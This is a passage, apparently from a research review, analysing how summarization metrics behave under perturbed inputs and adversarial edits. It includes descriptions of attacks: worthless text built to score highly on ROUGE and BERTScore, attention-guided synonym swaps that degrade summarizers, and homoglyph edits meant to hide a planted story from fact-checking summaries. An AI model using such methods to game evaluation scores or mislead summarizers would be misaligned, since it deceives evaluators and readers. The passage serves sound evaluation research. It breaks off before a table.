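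The rise probably occurs because Gabriel and colleagues scored each summary against the whole article instead of a reference summary. Adding a word raises the score if the article contains an occurrence of it that the summary hasn't already matched, and a long article is likely to contain "did" and "not". Adding those words lowers ROUGE-1 when the reference is short and lacks them, as in the court example. Even against the whole article, negations and opposites hardly changed ROUGE-1 for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries (14.33 to 14.38) and lowered it for summaries of dialogues (26.55 to 25.58).

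These drops may also look small because the program often found nothing to change. At the highest level, the BBC summaries contained an average of only 1.6 errors of the first kind and 1.3 of the second.

In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o put a factual error into every sentence of human-written film summaries, changing as few words as possible. Scored against the originals, the altered summaries got 81.61 for ROUGE-L and 92.15 for BERTScore, where an exact copy gets 100. The paper also introduces a score designed to check facts, which fell from 95.42 to 40.81.

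On the same film dataset, ordinary summaries from the smaller model GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.68 for ROUGE-L and 81.05 for factual accuracy. ROUGE-L therefore ranks a text with an error in every sentence far above a mostly accurate one, because the false text copies most of the reference's wording. The comparison is extreme by design, since no model sees the reference before it writes.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, damaged summaries step by step. They used 100 news articles, each with its original summary and ten more written by other people. They damaged the original and scored it against the other ten, so that the undamaged version was a good summary but not a copy of its references. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L fell steadily as they negated more sentences or swapped more names. They wanted to know whether errors cause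 a "commensurate drop" in the score, but a metric passes their test if its score falls at every step, by any amount. ROUGE's results on negation and names therefore show that it is sensitive to these errors, but not that its score falls in proportion to them.

When He and colleagues cut off the ends of summaries, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore all failed to detect the damage. They found that BERTScore's recall fell as the text got shorter but its precision rose, and the two changes cancelled out in F1. They suspect that different people's summaries of the same article overlap more at the start than at the end, so cutting the end removes mostly unmatched words. The same would happen with ROUGE, for the reason given above for deleted words.

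In a robustness test, an edit that makes the model stop early could leave F1 unchanged even though the summary has lost information. Reporting precision and recall alongside F1 would reveal the loss. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L failed a test that altered punctuation, which many ROUGE programs delete before scoring.

All these experiments use errors planted by researchers. Gehrmann and colleagues caution that such errors rarely match the ones real summarizers make. Gabriel and colleagues checked this by labelling the factual errors in 250 BBC summaries written by T5. If a metric tracks errors, its correlation with the number of errors should be strongly negative. It was 0.07 for ROUGE-1, −0.10 for ROUGE-2 and −0.17 for BERTScore. So even the metrics that fell reliably after planted errors were of little use for detecting real ones.

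### Rewriting that should leave the score alone

A valid metric's score should also stay about the same when only the wording changes. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) tested this with summaries of scientific papers, 50 from each of four collections. They used the language model Llama-3.3-70B to lengthen or shorten each summary in several steps without changing its content. They counted a score as stable if it changed by less than 5% of its original value.

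ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L all fell with each step of rewriting, whether the summaries grew or shrank. BERTScore was no more stable. The test depends on Llama having kept the content as instructed. If it didn't, some of the drop could be justified.

Cachola and colleagues also made each summary worse by adding up to five sentences from unrelated papers. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L again fell at every step, so both scores fell for harmless rewriting as well as for irrelevant padding. The published correlations don't give the size of each fall, so padding may still have lowered the scores more than rewriting did.

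When Cachola and colleagues rebuilt each summary one sentence at a time, ROUGE-1 tended to fall as the summary became more complete, which is hard to explain. They suggest that ROUGE rewards short openings that overlap the reference. But if the reference is the full summary of m words, an opening of k words scores 2k/(k + m), which rises with every added sentence. The fall may come from averaging summaries of different lengths. One of the four collections has one-sentence summaries, which are complete at the first step and would then drop out of the average.

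Metrics that don't use a reference summary have similar problems. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tests six that check a summary's facts. The scores from all six changed to some degree when only the wording changed, and one metric consistently mishandled negated sentences that were logically equivalent to the originals, as "not illegal" is to "legal".

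Whether an edit damages a summary can also depend on the language. Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, built a test set in six Indian languages to evaluate 29 metrics. It includes reordered sentences, though they point out that word order in these languages is flexible. A reordering that garbles an English sentence may leave a Hindi one acceptable, so a fall in ROUGE-2 that would be correct for the English summary could wrongly penalize the Hindi one.

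### High scores for text that is not a summary

In *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, Mu and Lim (2022) wrote a program that produces worthless text with high scores, the reverse of the usual test, which damages good summaries to see whether their scores fall. The program's output combines broken fragments of the article with a string of meaningless symbols. They ran two slightly different versions on the 11,490 CNN and Daily Mail test articles and compared them with six real summarizers. The scores below are again on a scale from 0 to 100. METEOR is an overlap metric that also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word.

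| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 33.1 | 86.44 |
| Bottom-Up | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 | 34.2 | 87.71 |
| PNBERT | 42.69 | 19.60 | 38.85 | 41.2 | 87.73 |
| T5 | 43.52 | 21.55 | 40.69 | 38.6 | 88.66 |
| BART | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 40.5 | 88.62 |
| SimCLS | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 40.5 | 88.85 |
| Worthless text, version 1 | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 39.6 | 87.80 |
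| Worthless text, version 2 | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 40.6 | 87.80 |

Version 2 beat every real summarizer on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and came second on METEOR. It did less well on ROUGE-2 and BERTScore, but still beat three of the six systems on each. Combining the metrics didn't reveal the trick either. When Mu and Lim averaged each system's ranks on ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore, their program came second, behind SimCLS and ahead of BART.

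For BERTScore alone they needed even less. A single punctuation mark averaged about 89.2 against ordinary sentences, higher than any summarizer in the table.

These results matter when the ROUGE score stays the same in a robustness test, because ROUGE-1 might not fall at all even if the edited input made the model write disconnected fragments of the article. The results don't mean that published ROUGE scores come from nonsensical summaries, since ordinary models aren't built to fool a metric.

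A grammar check can catch such text. On a sample of 100 articles, an automatic grammar corrector scored the worthless text at 2.64 and the real systems between 1.59 and 2.17, with higher scores being worse. Comparing sentence structure with the reference worked less well, placing the worthless text in the middle of the real systems.

ROUGE can give a low score to text that other metrics wrongly score highly. He et al. tested UniEval, which uses a language model to judge whether a summary is good, on a short text containing only praise of itself as a coherent summary. The text scored 0.905 on UniEval, above the 0.864 for the human-written summaries. On ROUGE-L it scored 0.126, below the 0.286 for the human-written ones.

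## Studies that edit the input with typos, homoglyphs, synonyms and reordering

In 2024, Thota and Nilizadeh tested summarization models on inputs altered by eleven kinds of edit. The models are now old, so the results are not a guide to current systems. The study is still instructive because it reports two measures for every edit, and which edits do the most harm often depends on the measure.

### Eleven edits and two measures

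Thota and Nilizadeh had each model combine two or three documents on the same subject into one summary. The documents were news articles from the Multi-News collection and scientific papers from the Multi-XScience collection. The models were three dedicated summarizers (BART-Large, T5-Small and Pegasus-Large), each trained further on 2,000 examples per collection, and three chatbots (GPT-3.5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro).

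The edits exploit lead bias, the tendency of summarizers to rely on a document's opening sentences. Thota and Nilizadeh imagined an attacker who plants a false story and wants a fact-checking service's summaries to leave it out. Ten of the eleven edits change the first two or three sentences of the first document or move one of them, and the other moves the whole document to the end of the set. They chose words to alter by picking the most distinctive ones in the opening sentences and keeping only those that also appeared in the summary. Changing these words is more likely to affect the summary than putting a typo in a random word.

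Their first measure is the lead-sentence inclusion rate:

inclusion rate = document sets whose summary still contains the lead sentences ÷ all document sets

The second is the change in ROUGE. Here are both for BART-Large on Multi-News, starting with the edit that lowered ROUGE-1 least:

| Edit | ROUGE-1 | Relative drop | Inclusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.325 | – | 87.4% |
| Synonym | 0.274 | 16% | 36.2% |
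| Paraphrased sentences | 0.240 | 26% | 13.8% |
| Letters swapped | 0.210 | 35% | 26.7% |
| Letter inserted | 0.197 | 39% | 18.8% |
| Document moved | 0.190 | 42% | 10.9% |
| Word deleted | 0.187 | 42% | 23.2% |
| Sentences in homoglyphs | 0.178 | 45% | 11.6% |
| Letter deleted | 0.172 | 47% | 17.4% |
| Sentence moved | 0.163 | 50% | 20.2% |
| Letter replaced by a homoglyph | 0.162 | 50% | 14.4% |
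| Word in homoglyphs | 0.151 | 54% | 16.3% |

Moving the document removed the lead sentences most often, but six other edits lowered ROUGE-1 more. Paraphrasing removed them almost as often and lowered ROUGE-1 less than every other edit except synonym replacement.

The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.30 for this table, where 1 means they put the edits in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. This value, for BART-Large on Multi-News, is the lowest of the six combinations of model and collection; the other five are between 0.49 and 0.80. Eleven edits are too few for a precise figure. The inclusion rates shown here come from the paper's table, but in its text, BART-Large's 20.2% is the rate for paraphrasing, 13.8% for homoglyph sentences and 11.6% for moved sentences. If the text is right, the correlation rises to 0.64.

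Some disagreement between the measures is expected, because the inclusion rate concerns a few particular sentences, while ROUGE compares the whole summary with another text. If two articles report the same event, a model can omit the opening sentences of the first, take the same fact from the second and keep most of its ROUGE score. It can also keep the opening sentences and get a lower ROUGE score because the rest of the summary changed.

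The inclusion rate also depends on how Thota and Nilizadeh decide that a summary "contains" a sentence, which they don't explain for edited sentences. For clean ones, their flowchart mentions cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are. If they also used it to compare summaries with the edited sentences, they could have counted a fact as missing when the summary stated it in ordinary letters or in the original wording. That would make the rate too low, especially for homoglyphs and paraphrases.

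The paper computes ROUGE against "the original summary", which is probably the human-written one. If it were the model's own summary of the unedited articles, BART-Large's score before any edits would be 1, not 0.325.

### Moving a document without changing a word

Moving a document to the end of the set doesn't change the spelling of any word, so a copied typo or homoglyph can't explain the fall in ROUGE. The model must have selected different content or worded it differently, and the inclusion rate of 10.9% suggests it selected different content.

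When the input articles are reordered, a summarizer that treats position as a sign of importance will draw on whichever article now comes first, and the resulting summary may be just as good. The reference summary stays the same, so the ROUGE score falls only to the extent that the new summary overlaps the reference less.

*Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (Giorgi et al., 2022) found that shuffling the articles in Multi-News barely changed the ROUGE scores of two summarizers, PRIMERA and Pegasus. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L rose by 0.06 for PRIMERA and fell by 0.05 for Pegasus, a relative drop of about 0.2%. By contrast, in the study by Thota and Nilizadeh, moving one article cut Pegasus-Large's ROUGE-1 from 0.37 to 0.17, or 54%.

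The two experiments differ in ways that could explain part of the gap. A random shuffle sometimes leaves the first article in place, which dilutes the effect, though not by a factor of hundreds. Truncation may matter more, because Giorgi and colleagues gave each article an equal share of the model's maximum input, so no article could fall outside it. Thota and Nilizadeh chose sets close to the limit of 1,024 tokens, and any set that exceeded it would have lost its end.

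On WCEP-10, another news collection, shuffling the articles lowered the average score by 0.86 and 0.98 points for two models, or a little under 3%. The articles in WCEP-10 are partly sorted by relevance, so Giorgi and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to rely on the first ones.

A second comparison raises doubts about the size of the drops that Thota and Nilizadeh report. To measure chance overlap, Giorgi and colleagues scored length-matched, human-written summaries of the wrong articles. On Multi-News, the three ROUGE scores averaged about 13.4 points, or 0.134. ROUGE-1 is normally the highest of the three, so it must have been higher. T5-Small's ROUGE-1 was 0.12 after Thota and Nilizadeh moved a document. A summary of the right articles in a different order should overlap the reference more than a summary of the wrong articles does, unless the output was very short.

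The paper's appendix gives separate ROUGE-1 scores for the summaries that kept the edited sentences. Each of these 66 scores is lower than the corresponding score for the full set by exactly 0.03 for edits to letters and words, and by exactly 0.12 for edits to sentences and documents. Averages measured separately on different groups of summaries would not differ by such constant amounts. One of the scores is 0, which would mean that T5-Small's summaries shared no word with the comparison text, not even "the".

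The inclusion rates have a smaller problem. Thota and Nilizadeh report testing the chatbots on 2,000 document sets, so every percentage should be a multiple of 0.05, but many, such as 92.13%, are not. They publish no margins of error or human ratings for the edited inputs, and no ROUGE scores for the chatbots. The edits plausibly lowered ROUGE for the older summarizers, but the reported size of the drops is not reliable enough to base conclusions on.

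### Why look-alike letters disturb a model

The inclusion rates do show a difference between kinds of edit that fits what researchers know about how models read text. These are the rates on Multi-News:

| Edit | BART-Large | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.7% | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Letter deleted | 17.4% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| Synonym | 36.2% | 87.3% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
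| Letter replaced by a homoglyph | 14.4% | 80.9% | 87.2% | 82.9% |
| Word in homoglyphs | 16.3% | 36.6% | 64.7% | 32.9% |
| Document moved | 10.9% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 11.9% |

A missing letter hardly affected the chatbots, but a word written entirely in look-alike letters affected them much more, even though it looks less damaged to a human reader.

The reason probably lies in the model's tokenizer, which is separate from the one in the scoring program. The model's tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "court" is usually one piece, but if the "o" is Cyrillic, the whole word no longer matches a piece and the tokenizer splits it, perhaps into "c", the Cyrillic letter and "urt". If the vocabulary lacks the Cyrillic letter too, many tokenizers use the raw bytes that encode it. The resulting sequence is rare in the training data, so the model has to infer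 the word from its context. Replacing every letter makes this harder because it also removes familiar pieces such as "urt".

Typos split words in a similar way, but into more familiar pieces. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) show that GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps "doctor" whole but cuts "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". They trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, then asked them simple multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, with and without edits. With homoglyphs, the models lost 11% of their accuracy on average, from 3% with the best tokenizers to 28% with the worst. The benchmark has only 40 basic questions in English, so a difference of 3% is about one question.

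An edit can cause errors even when it doesn't split a word into more tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of the 14 models got it wrong. Both words are single tokens, but the edit gives the model a familiar word with the wrong meaning.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, looked at what happens inside the model and compared typos with filler such as "um" and "you know", which lengthens the input without breaking any words. Qwen3.5-9B answered 84.5% of school mathematics problems correctly with clean text and 84.0% with filler, but only 56.9% when one word in ten had two neighbouring letters swapped, so longer input did not explain the drop caused by typos.

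They also measured attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a model gives each part of the input. The broken pieces received up to 53% of the attention in Qwen3.5-9B when 30% of the words had swapped letters. Redirecting attention to where it would go in the clean text made three of four models significantly worse, because the pieces in those positions were still wrong. Also restoring the clean pieces recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the models.

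### What can happen to an edited word

A summarizer can restore an edited word to the original, copy the edited form, garble it or leave it out. *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of all four. When "attorney" became "barrister", a BART summary contained the non-word "barris". When "conference" became "confecence", the summary dropped the conference and moved the meeting to Greece, which the input hadn't mentioned. When "wildfire" became "bonfire", one summarizer copied "bonfire" and another restored "wildfire".

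Each outcome has a different effect on ROUGE. Suppose the input spells "court" with a Cyrillic "о", and both the reference and the clean output are the sentence about the peace deal used earlier. With Google's rouge-score package, which splits words at foreign letters, the scores are:

| Treatment of "court" | Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-1 after converting look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored | the court ruled that the new peace deal was legal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
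| Copied | the cоurt ruled that the new peace deal was legal | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Garbled | the curt ruled that the new peace deal was legal | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Omitted, with its clause | the new peace deal was legal | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last column suggests a simple way to separate copied letters from other changes. Score the output as it is, then convert the look-alike letters and score it again:

drop due to copied letters = converted score − unconverted score

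remaining drop = clean score − converted score

NFKC normalization isn't enough to convert homoglyphs back to ordinary letters, so the conversion also needs a table of look-alikes. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of hidden marks in text, notes this too.

The same approach works for typos and synonyms. If the researcher keeps a list of the edits, a program can use it to change "bonfire" back to "wildfire" in the output before rescoring. The program can also search the output for each original word and close misspellings of it, to distinguish garbled words from omitted ones.

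Thota and Nilizadeh didn't rescore their outputs, but copied letters are unlikely to explain much of BART-Large's 54% drop. A summary of the same length would have to lose 54% of its matching words for its score to fall that far. The edits changed a few keywords in two or three sentences, and many of the matches in a long summary are common words such as "the" and "of", which the edits didn't target.

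In one example of a homoglyph edit, a news report opened by saying that authorities in the Russian city of Samara had asked residents to shower in pairs to save water during the World Cup. The summary of the unedited report began with this request. After the word "save" was respelled with look-alike letters, the new summary described the city's water supply and left out the showers. It still scores 0.56 on ROUGE-1 against the original summary because both contain the sentence about the water supply. The score shows that the summary changed, but not that it lost its most newsworthy fact.

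### Synonyms chosen to do the most damage

Chen and colleagues didn't pick their synonyms at random. Their program, SummAttacker, works as follows:

1. It finds the word that gets the most attention while BART writes its summary, skipping names of people and places.
2. It has BART suggest ten replacements that fit the context, and removes antonyms and very common words.
3. It calculates which replacement would most reduce the probability that BART gives to the reference summary, and inserts that one.

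The tests used Gigaword, whose inputs have about 70 words, and CNN and Daily Mail articles, which average about 700. On Gigaword, changing one word lowered the ROUGE-1 score of SSTIA, a summarizer trained on augmented data, by 4.01 points, a relative drop of about 10%. On the longer articles, changing 5% of the tokens lowered the average ROUGE score of another summarizer, R3F, by 7.33 points, or about 21%.

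These drops are much smaller than those Thota and Nilizadeh reported, although SummAttacker looks for the most harmful words. SummAttacker also targets ROUGE almost directly, because a replacement that makes the reference summary less probable is likely to make the model use other wording, which lowers ROUGE whether or not the new wording is wrong. The results show how vulnerable the models are to an attacker who can inspect their internal calculations, but probably overstate the effect of an ordinary choice between two synonyms.

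Two of the published examples show how poorly the drop in ROUGE reflects the harm to the summary. In the first, "spokesman" became "spokesperson" in a report about Fidel Ramos, then president of the Philippines. SSTIA's summary changed from "philippine president may need heart surgery" to "ramos may need heart surgery", which omits his office but is still accurate. The reference is "philippine president hospitalized may need heart surgery", so ROUGE-1 falls from 2 × 6/13 to 2 × 4/12, or from 0.92 to 0.67. In the second, "wildfire" became "bonfire", and the new summary described winds pushing a bonfire towards a ski resort in California, although the fire was in Idaho. ROUGE-1 falls only from 0.52 to 0.44.

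Human raters scored the edited articles but not the summaries. On a scale from 1 to 5, the score for meaning fell from 4.4 to 4.1 on Gigaword and from 4.4 to 4.0 on the longer articles, so the edits mostly preserved the meaning. One exception replaced "government" with "party" in a report about Barack Obama's economic policies, and the summary then described him as supporting the Republicans' economic policies.

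In a separate test, Chen and colleagues replaced words in Gigaword with real human misspellings, and the scores of both BART and SSTIA fell on every metric. In one example, the input contained "sokker fun" for "soccer fan", and SSTIA restored both words. But its summary described fans injured in a stampede, where the input reported deaths, and left out the overcrowding that caused them, which counting restored spellings alone would miss.

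Whether synonyms are worse than typos depends on the model, the task and how researchers choose the synonyms. In Thota and Nilizadeh's study, synonyms lowered the dedicated summarizers' ROUGE-1 less than any other edit, but they made the chatbots leave the lead sentences out of their summaries more often than a deleted letter did. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), where a language model graded students' answers, synonyms did the most damage of any edit. An automatically chosen synonym can be wrong for its context, as when Thota and Nilizadeh's program changed a court "hearing" to a "listening". A summarizer can ignore such a word, but a grader may be right to lower the student's score for it.

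### Newer models and tasks with checkable answers

Recent typo studies mostly use questions with a known correct answer. This avoids the problem of rewording, because the model's phrasing doesn't affect whether its answer is correct.

The effect persists in newer models. Zhu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on four benchmarks covering reading, common sense and mathematics. When 10% of the words contained a typo from a neighbouring key, its average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With its reasoning mode on, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. They tested GPT-5.4 on small subsets of the questions, so the difference between the two modes is uncertain, but reasoning clearly didn't prevent the drop.

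Part of the loss may come from edits that changed the question. If an edit swaps the digits of 48 to make 84, a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues examined this with four open models on mathematics problems that the models had solved before the edits. Character swaps made 77% of the answers wrong when they affected a number and 33% when they did not, so changed quantities explain only some of the errors.

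Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models in up to 12 languages. They based the typos on real keyboard layouts and left numbers and number words unchanged. With typos in 10% of the words, scores fell by 3.7% to 9.9%, depending on the model's family and size. Scores fell more in mathematics than in judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also fell on problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

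The effects were milder for English alone. Averaged over all tasks, the score fell by 5.6% for the Qwen models and 3.0% for OLMo, and rose by 2.0% for Gemma. *LANTERN* (2026) also found mixed results among small open models, with some losing accuracy when characters changed and two improving slightly.

Studies with the same typo rate can also report very different drops in score if they generate typos differently. Zhao and colleagues compared their keyboard typos with random letter changes on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. With 10% of words affected, the model scored 53.8 on mathematics with keyboard typos and 46.9 with random changes. At 70%, the scores were 38.8 and 12.0. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models are more robust to realistic typos because their training data contains similar ones.

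Larger models usually resist typos better. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that typos affecting 20% of the characters changed 16.0% of decisions for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6.0% for one with 9 billion. Altıntaş and colleagues found a weaker trend across all their edits. Average losses were 26%, 26% and 22% for models with 0.3, 1 and 7 billion parameters that shared a tokenizer.

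Typos also matter less when the rest of the text supplies the same information. Zhu and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to mathematics problems and put typos either in that sentence or in the part needed for the solution. Accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points when the typos were in the irrelevant sentence and by 21.0 points when they were in the needed part. In the study of decision models, typos changed no more than 3% of decisions about how urgently patients needed care, because the descriptions contained several clues to the same answer. They changed 28% of decisions on a test made of short sentence pairs.

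News articles also repeat their main facts, so a current model should be able to summarize most of them correctly despite a few typos. But the model can't use the rest of the article to correct a death toll or date that appears only once. If a typo turns 48 deaths into 84, the wrong figure will reduce the number of words in the summary that match the reference by at most one.

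## Studies that paraphrase the input

Unlike a typo, which damages only a few words, a paraphrase can change most of the words in a sentence while keeping its facts, so it tests whether a summarizer depends on the exact wording of its source. It also makes a drop in ROUGE harder to interpret, because the reference summary usually shares words with the original article and the paraphrase removes some of those shared words from the input.

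### Relevance paraphrasing

Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, reworded only the sentences that matter most for the summary. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each sentence of the reference summary, find the article sentence most similar to it. The measure of similarity, TF-IDF, compares the words of two sentences and gives rare words more weight than common ones.
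2. Have Meta's language model Llama-2-13B paraphrase each matched sentence, and put the new versions back into the article. All other sentences stay the same.
3. Have the model under test summarize the original article and the paraphrased one.
4. Score both summaries against the same reference, average each score over all articles, and report the change as a percentage of the original score.

The study used 11,490 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, 11,334 from XSum (BBC articles with one-sentence summaries), 4,214 Reddit posts, and 1,000 articles from News, a collection originally built for detecting fake news. The edits were small. In the CNN and Daily Mail set, where articles average 33 sentences and summaries nearly four, the paraphraser changed at most about one sentence in nine. Most paraphrases look faithful, although one published example changes the writer's age.

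Askari and colleagues published the study in 2025, but the four models date from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Databricks' Dolly-v2-7B. These models often wrote more sentences than the instructions asked for. Llama-2 kept to the requested number in only 46% of its original summaries. Askari and colleagues therefore scored a random selection of the sentences, which adds some noise. The changes, in percent, were:

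| Dataset | Metric | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 | Mistral | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | ROUGE-1 | −8.8 | −7.4 | −6.8 | −13.8 |
| | ROUGE-2 | −23.7 | −21.2 | −27.7 | −31.7 |
| | BERTScore | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −5.8 |
| XSum | ROUGE-1 | +16.2 | −2.8 | −3.7 | +0.7 |
| | ROUGE-2 | +13.0 | −8.1 | −13.9 | −3.6 |
| | BERTScore | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.0 | −0.5 |
| News | ROUGE-1 | −15.4 | −10.9 | −7.5 | −39.6 |
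| | ROUGE-2 | −37.0 | −28.4 | −19.4 | −50.3 |
| | BERTScore | −0.7 | −0.1 | +0.5 | −7.1 |
| Reddit | ROUGE-1 | −6.6 | −3.2 | −3.0 | −21.9 |
| | ROUGE-2 | −24.1 | −13.1 | −13.9 | −13.2 |
| | BERTScore | −0.8 | −0.1 | +2.1 | −18.8 |

ROUGE-1 fell in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, ROUGE-2 in 15 and BERTScore in 12. Askari and colleagues conclude that language models "are not consistent summarizers".

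The percentages in the table aren't comparable across metrics, because BERTScore has a much narrower range than ROUGE, so they don't show that the summaries lost much more wording than meaning. In the BBC experiment by Gabriel and colleagues, an unrelated summary scored 49% lower than the correct one on ROUGE-1, 85% lower on ROUGE-2 and only 4.4% lower on BERTScore. As shares of those drops, GPT-3.5's losses on CNN and Daily Mail articles are 18% for ROUGE-1, 28% for ROUGE-2 and 16% for BERTScore. A 0.7% fall in BERTScore may therefore be about as serious as an 8.8% fall in ROUGE-1. These shares are only illustrative, since the BBC drops come from a different dataset and from comparisons with whole articles.

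By the same standard, Dolly's 18.8% drop in BERTScore on Reddit is far larger than an unrelated summary would cause. Dolly may have returned empty or broken text for some posts.

### An increase that probably isn't real

GPT-3.5's 16.2% gain on XSum probably has little to do with paraphrasing. Askari and colleagues had it summarize the original articles in September 2023 and the paraphrased ones in December, and they note that OpenAI updates its models regularly. They also state that they used the November version, but the September summaries must have come from an earlier one. All the GPT-3.5 results may therefore compare two versions of the model as well as two versions of each article.

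They also repeated the experiment on a tenth of the articles with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, set to zero. GPT-3.5's gain on XSum became a loss of 3.4%. Mistral's BERTScore gains on News and Reddit disappeared, as did most of Dolly's BERTScore losses on CNN and Daily Mail articles and on News. Llama-2's ROUGE-1 on News went from a loss of 10.9% to a gain of 7.1%, although a tenth of News is only 100 articles. The drop on CNN and Daily Mail articles held up best, with all four models still losing between 5.7% and 10.5% of ROUGE-1.

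To measure the effect of chance, Askari and colleagues had each model summarize the same articles twice. GPT-3.5's ROUGE-1 changed by 0.3% on XSum and by no more than 2.4% on any dataset, so chance is unlikely to explain a gain of 16.2%. The check seems to have failed for the other three models. Their BERTScores changed by less than a millionth of a percent, which is what rounding errors produce when a program scores the same text twice. Their ROUGE scores changed slightly more, perhaps because of the random sampling that Grusky found in Google's scoring package.

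### The reference shares words with the original article

Suppose an article contains the sentence "The council voted on Monday to close the old swimming pool", and the reference summary is "council votes to close old swimming pool". The paraphraser changes the sentence to "On Monday, councillors decided to shut down the ageing pool". The model summarizes both articles in the same way, by repeating the sentence without the day:

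| Input | Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | the council voted to close the old swimming pool | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Paraphrased | councillors decided to shut down the ageing pool | 0.27 | 0.00 |

ROUGE-1 falls by 64%, although the model handled both versions the same way and left out no fact. To keep its score, it would have had to produce the reference's word "close" from an article that now has "shut down". A model that had memorized the original article in training might do this, and its higher ROUGE score would then reflect memorization.

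The loss is smaller in real summaries because many of the matching words are common ones that a paraphrase keeps. On a sample of ten sentences, Llama-2's paraphrases scored 0.61 on ROUGE-1 against the originals, so over half of the wording survived. But relevance paraphrasing is especially prone to this bias because it first selects the article sentences that share the most distinctive words with the reference, and rewording those sentences removes the most matches.

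Askari and colleagues also used Llama-2 to paraphrase an equal number of sentences that their program had not matched to the reference, in 2,000 articles from each of two datasets. ROUGE-1 fell by 1.6% on CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 7.1% when they paraphrased the matched sentences. On Reddit the losses were 0.7% and 3.9%. The size of the drop therefore depends on which sentences are paraphrased. The reason is unclear, because the matched sentences supply more of the summary's content and also more of the words it shares with the reference.

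Another test paraphrased the three article sentences closest to each reference sentence, instead of only the closest one. Llama-2's ROUGE-1 loss grew only from 2.5% to 3.1% on XSum and from 10.6% to 11.2% on News. Most of the effect therefore comes from the closest sentence, which again fits both explanations.

The differences between datasets fit the shared-wording explanation somewhat better. Li and colleagues describe CNN and Daily Mail summaries as relatively extractive, meaning they reuse much of the article's wording, and XSum summaries as more abstractive. A paraphrase should then remove fewer matches on XSum, and the losses there were smaller. BART and Pegasus, which Askari and colleagues tested separately, lost 13% and 14% of ROUGE-1 on CNN and Daily Mail articles but only 3% each on XSum. XSum articles also have fewer paraphrased sentences because their summaries are one sentence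 long, but this can't fully explain the smaller losses, because News also has one-sentence summaries and its scores fell much further.

BART's ROUGE scores generally fell more than Llama-2's, which Askari and colleagues attribute to BART's poorer overall performance. Another possible reason is that they used versions of BART and Pegasus that had been trained further for summarization. Such training teaches a model to imitate the wording of reference summaries, so BART may have started with more matching words to lose.

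A simple control would help to separate the effect of rewording from the effect of changed content. The researcher could paraphrase the clean outputs with the same paraphraser and score them against the reference. If the paraphraser keeps the meaning, any drop in ROUGE comes from rewording alone. A much larger drop after paraphrasing the input would then suggest that the content of the output had changed as well.

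### Did the content change too?

Askari and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that it did. First, they matched each summary sentence to the article sentence it most resembled, and found that models drew on different parts of the article after the paraphrase. They think the models lost important information as a result. But they matched the sentences with the same word-matching method as before. If a model turns "shut down" back into "close", its sentence may match some other part of the article that contains "close".

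The experiment at temperature zero weakens this evidence further. ROUGE still fell in most cases, but the distribution of source sentences changed much less than the scores did. Askari and colleagues suggest that the smaller sample may be the reason, but small samples usually make two distributions look more different. The result fits better with the models choosing similar content and wording it differently.

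#### The human ratings

Human readers can recognise the same content in different words. Askari and colleagues recruited 22 unpaid student annotators, who each read up to 30 articles and three summaries of each: the reference, the model's summary of the original article and its summary of the paraphrased article. Three students covered each of eight dataset-model pairs, all from XSum and Reddit. They rated faithfulness as 0 or 1, and coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The reference scored best in four pairs, the summary of the original article in three and the summary of the paraphrased article in one.

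Those counts make the paraphrased version look worse than the ratings do, because they ignore how the model's two summaries compared in the four pairs that the reference won. This table compares them directly:

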